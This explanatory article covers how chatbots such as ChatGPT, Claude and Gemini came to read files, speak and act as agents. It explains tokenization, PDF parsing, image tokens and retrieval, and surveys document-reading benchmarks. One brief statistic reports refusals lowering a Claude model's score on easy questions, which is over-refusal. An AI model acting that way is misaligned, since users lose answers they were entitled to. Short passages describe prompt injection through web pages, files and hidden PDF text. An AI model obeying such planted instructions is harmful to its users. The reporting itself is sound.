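# How language models came to read and write documents, hold spoken conversations and act on their own, and how these abilities fail

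## What a text-only chatbot was, and what was added to it

A chatbot is a program that replies to a person's messages in ordinary language. The American company OpenAI released the best-known one, ChatGPT, in 2022. At first, it could only take in text and reply in text. By late 2026, it could also take in contracts, spreadsheets and recordings, produce slide decks, hold a spoken conversation, and work for hours in a browser or in a user's accounts without anyone directing each step. Its main competitors, Claude from Anthropic and Gemini from Google, have added similar abilities.

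Language models can read and write documents, talk aloud and act on their own because of two changes to the text-only design. Engineers found ways to turn pages, pictures and sound into the units that a model already worked with, and they let ordinary software carry out some of what the model wrote.

### Tokens, the context window and training

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Software picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the end, and runs the calculation again on the longer text, so a reply of 300 pieces takes 300 rounds.

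These pieces are called tokens. In text, a token may be a common word, part of a rare one or a punctuation mark, and some languages need more tokens than others. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), which announced a later model, compares token counts for a 17-word English greeting and its translations. The company's previous method of splitting text used 27 tokens for the English version and 145 for the Gujarati, more than five times as many. The new model's method used 24 for English and 33 for Gujarati.

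Token counts matter because every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. The developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any attached document and the growing reply all have to fit. The model keeps nothing from one message to the next, so the software resends the earlier conversation each time. Someone who pastes in a long contract and discusses it all afternoon can fill the window. One remedy is compaction, which replaces a long session history with a shorter summary. After going through two hundred emails, for example, a system might keep half a page of notes about them, and the model can no longer use anything the notes leave out.

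A program that predicts text well will not necessarily answer questions, because on the web a question is often followed by another question. OpenAI (2022) described the further training that turned its model into ChatGPT. People wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate these conversations. Trainers then ranked different replies to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, a program that scores replies by predicting which ones people would prefer, and then adjusted the chatbot to produce replies with higher scores.

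The method produced a helpful program, but ChatGPT sometimes wrote answers that sounded plausible and were wrong. OpenAI put this well-known fault first in its list of limitations and gave three reasons why it was hard to fix. The reward training had no source of truth. Training the model to be cautious made it decline questions it could answer. Training it to imitate human answers misled it, because the right answer depends on what the model knows rather than what the trainer knows. OpenAI also reported that the model usually guessed at the meaning of an ambiguous request when it should have asked. In a chat window, the user can correct a wrong guess with one more message.

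### Pages, pictures and sound as tokens

Software can turn images and sound into tokens, as it does with text, by dividing an image into patches and a recording into short slices. The model uses these tokens, like those from text, as context for predicting what comes next. GPT‑4o was OpenAI's first model to process text, images and sound in a single network, as both input and output.

An earlier and simpler way to add speech was to connect the language model to separate programs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) announced a voice feature that used one program to transcribe the user's speech and another to read the reply aloud. The language model between them still handled only text. Documents present a similar choice, since a system can either extract the stored characters or give the model a picture of the page. The two methods can lose different information.

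A model is different from a deployed system, which is the model together with the file readers, tools, filters and interface around it. Many statements about what "the AI" can do are about the surrounding software. According to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, a help page current in December 2026, a paying user could upload a recording of up to six minutes and get a transcript from GPT‑6 at its fastest setting. The newer GPT‑6.2 could not transcribe uploads in the same chat window, and neither could Work, the part of ChatGPT meant for long tasks. Someone who tried only one of these could therefore wrongly conclude that ChatGPT can never transcribe a recording, or that it always can.

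### Output that software carries out

OpenAI wrote in its announcement *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) that "the only thing language models can do out-of-the-box is emit text". That text might contain good instructions, but another process had to follow them.

Plugins connected the model to outside tools. OpenAI's software placed a list of available tools in the model's context, with directions for using each. When a request needed a tool, the model wrote a tool call, which is structured output that the surrounding software executes. A call might contain the name of a function, such as "search mail", and the words to search for. The software, rather than the model, then ran the search and added the result to the context as more tokens.

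One of the first tools ran Python programs that the model had written, and let users upload files and download the results. OpenAI ran these programs in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that limits what a program can reach. The sandbox had temporary disk space and no internet connection, so a faulty program could damage little beyond the working files of that conversation. OpenAI's browsing tool could fetch web pages but not submit forms. Plugins from other companies, such as Expedia and Instacart, could do more, through interfaces that those companies had built for language models to call.

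Operator, which OpenAI released as a research preview in January 2025, could use most websites designed for people without needing a special interface. It took screenshots of a browser as input and produced clicks, scrolling and typing as output. In *Introducing Operator* (2025), OpenAI called it an agent and loosely defined agents as AIs "capable of doing work for you independently". A tighter definition is a model that repeatedly makes tool calls and reads the results until it determines that a task is finished. Looking up tomorrow's weather takes one call, but to book a campsite an agent may have to search, compare the options, find that the best one is full and try the next, choosing each step based on the last result.

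### One request, from speech to payment

Suppose a user says aloud: find the plumber's invoice, tell me what it says, and pay it.

The sound reaches the model as tokens, either directly or through a transcript. The model writes a tool call that searches the user's email, and the software returns a message with a PDF attached. Another call opens the PDF and adds its contents to the context as text, a page image or both. The system then says aloud that the bill is for $480 and is due on Friday. So far, it has worked with different materials from the 2022 chatbot but has done the same thing, which is to take in tokens and produce a statement that the user can still doubt.

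To pay the plumber, the agent opens the payment page and types in the amount and the account number. A carefully built system then stops for a confirmation, which means it asks the user to approve the payment. If the user agrees, the agent makes one more tool call to press the button and send the money.

A mistake early in this sequence affects the later steps. A misheard name brings up the wrong invoice, and a misread digit goes into the payment form. Account numbers were especially prone to error, at least in early 2025. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reported that Operator made errors with random-looking strings such as Bitcoin addresses, because it nearly always read the characters from the screenshot instead of copying and pasting them.

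Whether a product will finish the job depends partly on its maker's policy. OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that it had trained Operator's successor to ask permission before a purchase and to refuse bank transfers. The agent might therefore pay the plumber by card on the plumber's website but refuse to make a bank transfer. This training strongly influences the agent's behavior but does not guarantee it. In tests reported in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction, but it refused only 89% of the high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, that it was supposed to refuse.

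### When each ability arrived

ChatGPT acquired these abilities over about three and a half years, on the dates in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* and the company's launch announcements.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2022 | ChatGPT launches with text in and text out |
| 23 March 2023 | OpenAI announces plugins, including web browsing and code execution, for a small group of users |
| 6 July 2023 | Code execution with file upload starts reaching all subscribers to the paid Plus plan |
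| 25 September 2023 | Voice conversation and image input begin rolling out |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT‑4o combines text, images and sound in one model, with its new voice features to follow later |
| 23 January 2025 | Operator works in a browser for subscribers to the Pro plan in the United States |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent combines a browser, a command-line terminal and connected apps |
| 8 July 2026 | GPT‑Live brings voice that can listen while it speaks |
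| 9 July 2026 | ChatGPT Work takes on projects lasting hours, across apps and files |
| 23 September 2026 | Voice users can ask Work to create documents, use connected apps or operate a browser |

The September 2026 step put all three abilities into a single spoken request. By then, more than 150 million people a week were already talking to ChatGPT by voice or dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026).

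Anthropic released general computer use three months before OpenAI released Operator. Its *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced a public test on 22 October 2024 in which developers could have Claude look at a screen, move the cursor, click and type. The company called the feature "at times cumbersome and error-prone". Anthropic added an analysis tool, which runs code, on 24 October 2024 and support for both the text and the visual elements of PDFs on 1 November, according to its *Release Notes*. On 26 August 2025 it added an experimental Chrome extension, which was open to all paying subscribers by 18 December, according to its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*. Claude Cowork, an agent in the desktop app, became generally available on 9 April 2026, according to Releasebot's *Claude Apps Release Notes*. Claude gained a voice mode in 2025,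 and in 2026 Android Authority reported that this mode could use a person's connected apps. Google made a limited release of agents with Gemini 2.0 at the end of 2024, according to ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* (2025).

### Why a wrong action differs from a wrong sentence

A false statement from a text-only chatbot does harm only if someone believes it and acts on it. That happens often enough, but the person always has a chance to check the statement or ignore it. An agent acts on its own, so its mistake may already have changed something by the time anyone reads about it.

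Before releasing Operator, OpenAI tested the model without its safeguards on 100 prompts resembling tasks it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. It published the results in the product's system card, a developer's report on a model's safety tests and safeguards. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two cases of email labels removed in bulk, a food order with the wrong item, and a reminder to take medication set for the wrong date. The sample was small, the company chose the prompts, and the model is nearly two years old, so the 13% error rate is weak evidence about current agents. The distinction between errors that are easy to undo and more serious ones is more durable. If a chatbot had only written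 down the wrong date for a pill, the user would have had a chance to notice, whereas a reminder set for the wrong date doesn't go off on the right day.

Confirmations are meant to let a person check an action before it happens, as the reader of a text-only chatbot could. OpenAI found that Operator asked for confirmation on 92% of 607 test tasks that called for it, and estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. They offer no protection when the system fails to ask, or when the user approves an action without looking closely, as a person may do after agreeing to forty harmless requests.

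Some of the new failures have no counterpart in a text-only program. A system that produces speech could imitate a real person, a danger that OpenAI raised when it introduced voice in 2023. Once a model takes in web pages, files and recordings, strangers can put text into its context, including instructions that the model may follow (prompt injection). In the 2022 design, the text in the context came from the developer, the user and the model, unless the user pasted in something else.

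Users are also present less often. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes tasks that run on a schedule while the user is away. In one example, an agent uses new workplace messages to update documents, then shares important changes with the team. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI began rolling out agents called dots, which stay on permanently and keep working between conversations. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs, and decides beforehand what it may do without asking.

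## How a document becomes model input

A language model cannot take in a PDF directly. Other software first has to turn the file into tokens, and anything this software leaves out does not reach the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now give their models both the text extracted from a PDF and an image of each page.

### Extracting the text

A PDF stores characters with their fonts and positions, more like a set of printing instructions than a word-processor file. It may place a "4" at one point on the page and an "8" slightly to its right without recording that both belong to an invoice total. Some PDFs carry tags that mark headings, paragraphs and tables, but many do not. Text-extraction software therefore has to reconstruct the reading order from the positions. It joins characters that nearly touch into words, words at the same height into lines, and neighboring lines into blocks, and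 then guesses the order of the blocks.

Text-extraction software handles a one-column letter with little trouble. On a two-column page, software that reads straight across will join half a sentence from the left column to half a sentence from the right. Tables are hard too. An invoice that lists labor at $300, parts at $180 and a total of $480 may come out as "Labor Parts Total 300 180 480". Every character is right, but the model has to match each amount to its label.

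A scanned page is an image and contains no characters, so text extraction returns nothing. Getting the text requires optical character recognition (OCR), which identifies letters in an image. Traditional OCR uses one program to find the areas that contain text, another to recognize the characters in each area, and more software to put the results in order. Newer systems use a single model that takes the page image as input and generates the text token by token. A chatbot's own model can do this if it accepts images. Many scanners run OCR themselves and store the result as an invisible text layer behind the image, in which case extraction returns that text, including any recognition mistakes.

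### From a page image to tokens

Software first draws the page as an image, a grid of pixels that each have three numbers for red, green and blue. An image encoder, a neural network usually placed before the language model, then turns the pixels into tokens. The AllSpark Team's *ResVision* (2026) describes, stage by stage, the encoder of Qwen3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

The encoder cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch holds 768 numbers, three color values for each of its 256 pixels, which the encoder converts into a new list of numbers. A transformer, the type of network that language models also use, then adjusts each patch's list using the lists of the other patches, so the list for a patch showing the left half of a letter can reflect the right half in the next patch. Finally, a small network merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token,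 a list of 2,048 numbers. The language model also receives each token's row and column, which give its position on the page.

A page of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 1,024 ÷ 16 = 64 patches along each side, or 64 × 64 = 4,096 in all. Merging each 2 × 2 block of patches into one token leaves 32 × 32 = 1,024 tokens. *VTCBench* (2025), a test of how well models read long texts from pictures, gives the general formula for the number of tokens in the older Qwen3-VL as height × width ÷ (16 × 16 × 4).

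The same page might take more or fewer tokens as text than as a picture. Anthropic's *PDF support*, a documentation page current in November 2026, puts the text of a typical page at 1,500 to 3,000 tokens. Sending a page with 2,000 tokens of text as a picture would use about half as many tokens. But a picture takes the same number of tokens however little is on the page, so the plumber's invoice would still take 1,024 as a picture, though its text is perhaps 150 tokens.

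Other companies count image tokens differently. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* divides a 1,024-pixel square into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and multiplies the number of patches by 1.2, which gives 1,229 tokens, or about half a cent at $4 per million. Anthropic counts one token per patch of 28 by 28 pixels and rounds up, so the same square has 37 patches along each side, or 1,369 tokens. Developers using Google's Gemini 4 set a level of detail, and Google's guide *Media resolution* (as of October 2026) lists the approximate number of tokens per PDF page at each level. Google's smaller Gemma 3 shrinks every image to 896 by 896 pixels and averages its 4,096 patches in blocks of sixteen, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026).

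| System | How it counts | Tokens for a 1,024-pixel square page |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | One token per 28-pixel patch | 1,369 |
| OpenAI's worked example | 32-pixel patches, times 1.2 | 1,229 |
| Qwen3.8 | 16-pixel patches, merged in twos each way | 1,024 |
| Gemini 4, default for PDFs | Set amount per page | about 560 |
| Gemma 3 | 14-pixel patches of a resized image, averaged in fours each way | 256 |

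With fewer tokens, each one has to represent more of the page, and fine detail can be lost. *ResVision* tested this on Qwen3.8 with pairs of finely striped squares in which the light and dark stripes had swapped places. The encoder's first stage produced very different outputs for the two squares, but their final tokens were nearly the same. In a photograph of a shoe with four white stripes, the model counted three. Enlarging the photograph added no information, but the model then counted four because the stripes covered eight tokens instead of two. Higher resolution helps models read small print for the same reason, but doubling the width and height of a page image quadruples the number of tokens.

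### What each company does with each type of file

According to *File inputs*, OpenAI's guide for developers, as of November 2026, OpenAI's software extracts the text from a PDF and sends it to the model, along with an image of each page if the model accepts images. For a Word or PowerPoint file, it sends only the text, so a chart on a slide never reaches the model. OpenAI advises developers to convert such files to PDF first.

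Spreadsheets go through a separate process. The software reads up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-written summary and information about the column headers. If the model calculated total sales for a 5,000-row sheet from this input alone, the total would be wrong. For sums, charts and other detailed analysis, OpenAI recommends that developers use a tool that lets the model run commands on the file itself.

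These rules apply to programs that other companies build on OpenAI's models. The ChatGPT app has its own rules, which changed during 2026. In June, OpenAI's *Visual Retrieval with PDFs FAQ* said that ChatGPT could read images inside PDFs only for customers on the Enterprise plan, and its *File Uploads FAQ* said that on all other plans ChatGPT extracted the text and discarded the images. The help page current in December has no such restriction, and OpenAI says ChatGPT can now analyze text and images in PDFs, including charts and diagrams.

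ChatGPT may still leave out a PDF's images if the user saves the file to a project or adds it to the stored knowledge of a custom version of ChatGPT. It can therefore answer a question about a chart well in one chat and poorly in another, even when the PDF is the same. OpenAI recommends attaching the PDF directly to the conversation instead.

According to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, a help page from June 2026, ChatGPT Enterprise always passed spreadsheets to Python code. This suits a table of transactions. But when a user asked it to translate a spreadsheet with ten rows of text, it tried to do so with a Python library, which was less accurate than having the model translate the text directly.

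Claude handles PDFs much as OpenAI's models do. Anthropic converts each page into an image and supplies the extracted text alongside it. A request can include up to 600 pages, or 100 if the context window is smaller than a million tokens. Google's *Document understanding*, current in June 2026, describes the same combination for Gemini 3, with a limit of 1,000 pages and no charge for the extracted text. Gemini reads other file types as plain text, without their charts or formatting. Each PDF page image takes about 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens, depending on the setting, and Google says quality usually stops improving at 560.

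Giving a model both the extracted text and a picture of the page makes sense because each supplies information the other lacks. Extracted text gives the exact digits of an account number, which a model might misread in a picture. The picture shows which column a number is in, and whether a clause is crossed out or a box is ticked. The two can also disagree, since a file may store text that isn't visible on the page, and attackers can use such text for prompt injection.

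Combining text with page images uses many tokens for long files. A hundred pages with 2,000 text tokens each come to 200,000 tokens. For Claude, images of those pages at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels would add about 137,000 more.

### Searching a file instead of reading all of it

Retrieval avoids putting the whole file in the context window. Software splits the text into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, often with some overlap so that a sentence at a boundary stays whole. A separate model, called an embedding model, turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its developers train it to give passages with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The software stores these vectors in an index.

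When the user asks a question, the embedding model turns the question into a vector too. The software then scores each passage by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the question's vector *q* and the passage's vector *p*:

cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) ÷ (‖*q*‖ × ‖*p*‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is the first number in *q* times the first in *p*, plus the second times the second, and so on. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing by the lengths makes the score depend only on the vectors' directions. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

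If each vector had only two numbers and the question's vector were (3, 4), a passage at (5, 12) would score (15 + 48) ÷ (5 × 13), or about 0.97, and a passage at (4, −3) would score (12 − 12) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0. The software ranks all the passages by this score and puts the best few in the context with the question, and the model answers from those.

Searching by meaning works poorly for an invoice number or a rare surname, so many systems also search by keyword. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise used both kinds of search in June 2026 and also put as much of each file as it could directly into the context. Uploaded documents could take up to 110,000 tokens of a 128,000-token window. If a single document exceeded 110,000 tokens, the model received the first 110,000 and could reach the rest only through search.

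When there were several long documents, the software divided half of the 110,000 tokens equally among them and the other half in proportion to how much of each document remained after the equal share. If one report had 100,000 tokens and another had 300,000, the software would include about 39,000 tokens of the first and 71,000 of the second. A comparison of the two would be based mostly on their opening parts, plus whatever the search returned.

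Retrieval is much cheaper than sending the whole document. If a search returns five passages of 500 tokens each, they cost one cent at $4 per million input tokens, while 110,000 tokens of document cost 44 cents. The software resends the context with every message, so the user pays the difference again for each follow-up question. Caching, in which the provider keeps a processed document for reuse, reduces the difference, and Anthropic recommends it for repeated questions about the same PDF.

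Retrieval misses text that doesn't resemble the question. If page 3 of a contract defines "business day" in an unusual way, a question about the payment deadline may retrieve the clause on page 80 but not the definition. A handful of passages also can't show that a contract has no clause on some subject. OpenAI warned that its system could struggle to summarize very large documents or compare several of them. Models in its GPT series made one search per message. Its o-series models, which reasoned at greater length, typically made two or three, adjusting each to what the last one had found, but could struggle when a question needed more searches.

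Putting the whole file in the context removes the risk of a failed search, though the model can still overlook or misuse part of the file. The risk of such errors now looks small for questions about a single fact. In *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?*, Ge (2026) asked two recent Chinese models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, about one fact in a long text. Given plain text, both scored between 93% and 98% at every length tested, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. So if a file fits in the context, I/O cost is the main reason to search it instead of reading it all, at least for questions this simple.

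### Compressing text into pictures

A dense page can take fewer tokens as a picture than as text, so pictures might serve as a compressed form of text. Wei, Sun and Li (2025), in *DeepSeek-OCR*, tested the limits of this compression. Their model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, cuts a page 1,024 pixels square into the usual 4,096 patches. The early part of the encoder relates patches mainly to others nearby, which keeps the computation manageable. A compressor reduces the 4,096 patches to 256 tokens, and the later part of the encoder then relates every token to every other. A small language model writes out the text of the page from these tokens. A page 640 pixels square produces 100 tokens, and one 512 pixels square produces 64.

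The researchers tested the two smaller sizes on 100 English pages, each with 600 to 1,300 text tokens. The compression ratio is the number of text tokens divided by the number of image tokens.

| Text tokens on the page | Pages | Accuracy with 100 image tokens (compression) | Accuracy with 64 image tokens (compression) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 7 | 98.5% (6.7×) | 96.5% (10.5×) |
| 700–800 | 28 | 97.3% (7.5×) | 93.8% (11.8×) |
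| 800–900 | 28 | 96.8% (8.5×) | 83.8% (13.2×) |
| 900–1,000 | 14 | 96.8% (9.7×) | 85.9% (15.1×) |
| 1,000–1,100 | 11 | 91.5% (10.6×) | 79.3% (16.5×) |
| 1,100–1,200 | 8 | 89.8% (11.3×) | 76.4% (17.7×) |
| 1,200–1,300 | 4 | 87.1% (12.6×) | 59.1% (19.7×) |

The widely repeated summary is 97% accuracy at up to ten times compression and about 60% at twenty times, but the second figure comes from only four pages. Even at about the same compression, roughly 10.5 times, accuracy was 96.5% on the shortest pages and 91.5% on longer ones, perhaps because longer pages have more complicated layouts, as Wei and colleagues suggest. They also proposed that a chatbot could store old parts of a conversation as pictures and shrink them as they age, so that the pictures blur and its record gradually loses detail. This would be an alternative to compaction.

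Because a language model writes out the text, it may be guessing words that it cannot make out. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tested this with pages of random letters, which cannot be guessed from context. With 64 image tokens per page, DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy was 88% on ordinary typeset text and 20% on random letters. With 256 tokens, it was 98% and 62%. PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional pipeline, got about 90% of the random text right.

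Random letters are an extreme case. When Liang and colleagues replaced only key words with absurd ones, accuracy fell by 11 points with 64 tokens but by less than one point with 256. Still, DeepSeek-OCR misread "Squeaker" as "Square", and such a plausible guess is hard to spot in a part number or a surname. In a test on long stories, every version of the model failed somewhere between 8,000 and 10,500 tokens of text, a serious limit for a method meant to help with long documents.

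Most encoders pass image tokens to the language model row by row, left to right, whatever the layout. DeepSeek's next version, *DeepSeek-OCR 2* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2026), replaced part of the encoder with a small language model that produces a new sequence of tokens, which can follow the columns or a table. Each new token draws on the whole page and on the tokens before it. Errors in reading order fell by a third on a standard test, with no more than 1,120 tokens per page. PaddleOCR-VL, a system with separate stages, still had a higher overall score.

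Other researchers have combined compression with retrieval. *RAGOCR* (2026) compresses retrieved passages and criticizes earlier methods for ignoring the user's question when deciding how much to compress. *OpticalRAG* (2026) compresses much further, reducing a long document to 16 image tokens chosen to suit the question. On one set of questions about long documents, it scored 35.8, only about five points more than the same model without the document. On another set, it scored lower than methods that kept hundreds or thousands of text tokens.

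Counting input tokens also leaves out part of the cost. Ge gave five models the same articles as text and as pictures, at sizes chosen to protect accuracy. For the four general-purpose models, pictures cut the input by a factor of only 1.13 to 1.97, and at those and smaller sizes the models wrote 1.5 to 3.5 times as much, nearly all of it reasoning before the answer. Output tokens commonly cost about five times as much as input tokens. If *c* is the compression ratio, *r* the growth in output, and *w* the price of an output token relative to an input token, pictures save money only when

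(1 − 1/*c*) ÷ (*r* − 1) > *w* × (output tokens ÷ input tokens, both measured with text)

For an article of 6,000 tokens and an answer of 300 tokens, including the reasoning, the right-hand side is 0.25 when *w* is 5. For Kimi-K3, with *c* at 1.78 and *r* at 2.06, the left-hand side is 0.41, so the model saves money. For Qwen3.8, with *c* at 1.36 and *r* at 2.14, it is 0.23, so the model costs slightly more than it would with text.

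Qwen3.8 transcribed 98.7% of the words in the pictures correctly, so illegibility alone does not explain the extra reasoning. When Ge gave Kimi-K3 its own transcription as text, the model's reasoning returned to its usual length and its accuracy recovered. Pictures can reduce accuracy even when they are cheaper. On the single-fact questions with 128,000 tokens of text, using pictures cut the cost of running Kimi-K3 by about a third but lowered its score from 96% to 78%.

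## Where reading a document goes wrong

A wrong answer about a document tends to look the same whatever caused it. *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) sorts the causes by the step where they arise. Software may damage a page while converting it, a search may miss the page that matters, or the model may have everything it needs and still answer badly. These problems need different fixes, since a better search won't repair a table scrambled during conversion and a larger context window won't help a model that misreads a chart.

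### Lost layout

Suppose the owner of a small business uploads this table of yearly costs, in dollars, and asks whether costs rose in 2025.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 12,000 | 12,600 | 13,200 |
| Power | 3,100 | 3,400 | 3,900 |
| Repairs | 900 | 2,500 | 700 |

The top-left cell is empty. If text-extraction software skips it, the headings move one column to the left, putting "2024" above the 2023 figures and "2025" above the 2024 figures. The model then adds 12,600, 3,400 and 2,500 to get $18,500 for 2025, compares that with $16,000 for 2024, and gives an increase in costs of $2,500. Costs actually fell by $700, from $18,500 in 2024 to $17,800 in 2025.

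An owner who rechecks the model's arithmetic or searches the PDF for "12,600" will find nothing wrong, because the addition is correct and every cost is in the file. To catch the mistake, the owner has to read the heading above the number. People make similar mistakes. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) corrected the answer key of a widely used test and found values that human annotators had copied from an adjacent row. Zhang considered these errors the hardest to spot because the results were plausible and internally consistent.

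Merged columns produce garbled sentences. A reader would notice them at once in the extracted text, but the user usually sees only the model's fluent summary. OCR models that generate text can also add or drop material. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) collects reports of invented table rows, omitted passages and collapsed columns. The developers of olmOCR2, one such model, found that it made up text when given a blank page because a software bug had kept blank pages out of its training. Fixing the bug did not change its benchmark scores.

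The most common test of document parsing, OmniDocBench v1.6, has 1,651 pages of ten document types. Its overall score averages text accuracy, formula accuracy and a measure of how closely each table's structure and contents match the original. By October 2026 the best systems scored just under 97 out of 100. Li and colleagues compared eight leading systems and found that text scores differed by at most 1.75 points, but table scores ranged from 88.0 to 96.8.

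Scores are lower on tests other than OmniDocBench, which suggests that the leading systems fit OmniDocBench unusually well. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba, gives results for PureDocBench, a set of 1,475 pages, each in clean, digitally degraded and recaptured (for example, photographed) versions. OvisOCR2, which scored 96.6 on OmniDocBench, scored 81.5 on the clean pages and 66.5 on the recaptured ones. Its successor, OvisOCR3, scored 85.9 and 78.1.

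Averages also hide serious errors, since one wrong digit barely changes the score of a long page. In *ParseBench-2*, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by scoring errors on 4,317 pages according to the harm they could cause. A single error that could mislead a reader, such as a changed amount, must lower the score by at least ten points out of 100, while a harmless difference in formatting should not lower it at all. On one page, the parser Mistral OCR 4.1 produced a made-up table of percentages. An older metric gave both this output and a faithful copy 98.6, while the new one gave the output 58.7 and the faithful copy 100.

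| Test | Best specialized system | Best general-purpose model tested |
|---|---|---|
| OmniDocBench v1.6 | just under 97 | 93.7 (Qwen3.8-Max and Ovis2.6) |
| PureDocBench | 82.3 (OvisOCR3) | 80.6 (Qwen3.8-Max) |
| ParseBench-2 | 90.1 (LlamaParse) | 85.7 (Claude Opus 5.5) |

LlamaIndex, the company behind ParseBench-2, also makes LlamaParse, so its first place deserves some caution. The severity levels reflect the company's own judgment too.

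Tables that continue onto a second page also cause layout errors, because the continuation often has no headings. Alibaba tested whether systems could recognize such continuations in 491 pairs of pages. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, which scores 96.3 on OmniDocBench, recognized 28% of them, while Qwen3.8-Max recognized 99%.

Giving the model page images as well as text makes it much less dependent on the parser. In *Locating Failure*, a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered questions using the output of different parsers. On digitally created documents, the gap between the best and worst parser was 15.7 percentage points with text alone and 4.2 points with page images added. Results on scanned documents remained sensitive to the choice of parser.

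### Misread images

A picture helps only if the model interprets it correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved the original, which typically took about a minute. They also chose questions that at least one model had gotten wrong during development, so the scores don't show how often models fail in ordinary use.

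Each model answered every question six times, without tools. If it was right *c* times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all right is

C(*c*, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. One wrong answer in six reduces this chance from 1 to 5 ÷ 15, or one third. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance of 16 right answers out of 16, which Kelly and colleagues used as their main measure of reliability.

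| Model | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times | Right all 16 times, math and procedures | Right all 16 times, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 30.0% | 21.3% |

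The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Some of the gap for Claude models came from refusals, which lowered Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, a 97.8% success rate would have given 16 right answers in a row only about 70% of the time (0.978 to the power of 16). It did much better because its errors were concentrated in the same few questions. Asking again is therefore a poor check, since a model that gets a question wrong once will probably get it wrong the next time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt.

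Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, though only 58% of the questions included an image. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). An AI model assigned these causes, and a second model chose the same cause in 84% of cases. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its reliability from 55.1% to 97.5% on math and procedures, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

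In a document, such an error might be a bar read against the wrong gridline or a ticked box read as empty. In 40% of the failures, the answer was nearly right, either off by one or with a single wrong element. The human testers did best on the visual questions and worst on math and logic, while the models did the reverse. People are therefore likely to trust a model most where it is weakest, since someone who finds a chart easy to read may see no reason to check the model's reading of it. On ParseBench-2, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.1 on tables but 74.1 on charts.

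### Pages that the search missed

If retrieval finds only some of the relevant passages, the model may write an answer from them that looks complete. Suppose a company asks which of its supplier contracts expire this year, and the search finds four of the five. The model lists four suppliers with the correct dates, and checking each entry would not reveal the missing one.

*Locating Failure* measured how leaving out a needed page affects accuracy on questions that require several pages. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 39.2% correctly with all the necessary pages, 18.5% without the one of these that the search program had ranked lowest, and 15.9% without the one ranked highest. The similar drops suggest that a low rank is a poor reason to leave a page out.

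*XL-DocBench* (2026) tests whole systems on very long files, with 1,519 questions checked by human experts. Half the questions concern at least 211 pages, up to a maximum of 2,303. The best system, GPT-5.4 with a search system called SimpleDoc, answered 44.0% correctly. GPT-5.4 scored 37.3% when given as much of the extracted text as would fit, and 35.0% and 32.2% with two other search systems, so retrieval helped only when the search was good. No system scored above 30.8% on questions like the one in the supplier example, which ask whether a set of items is complete. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

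Scores on the older MMLongBench-Doc are higher. It has 1,082 questions about 135 PDFs, which average 47.5 pages. A third of the questions require evidence from more than one page, and a fifth have no answer in the document. GPT-4o led the original 2024 evaluation with 44.9%. By October 2026, *DocPilot* (2026), a system that directs a model's search through a document, had reached 72.8% accuracy with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human experts scored 65.8%.

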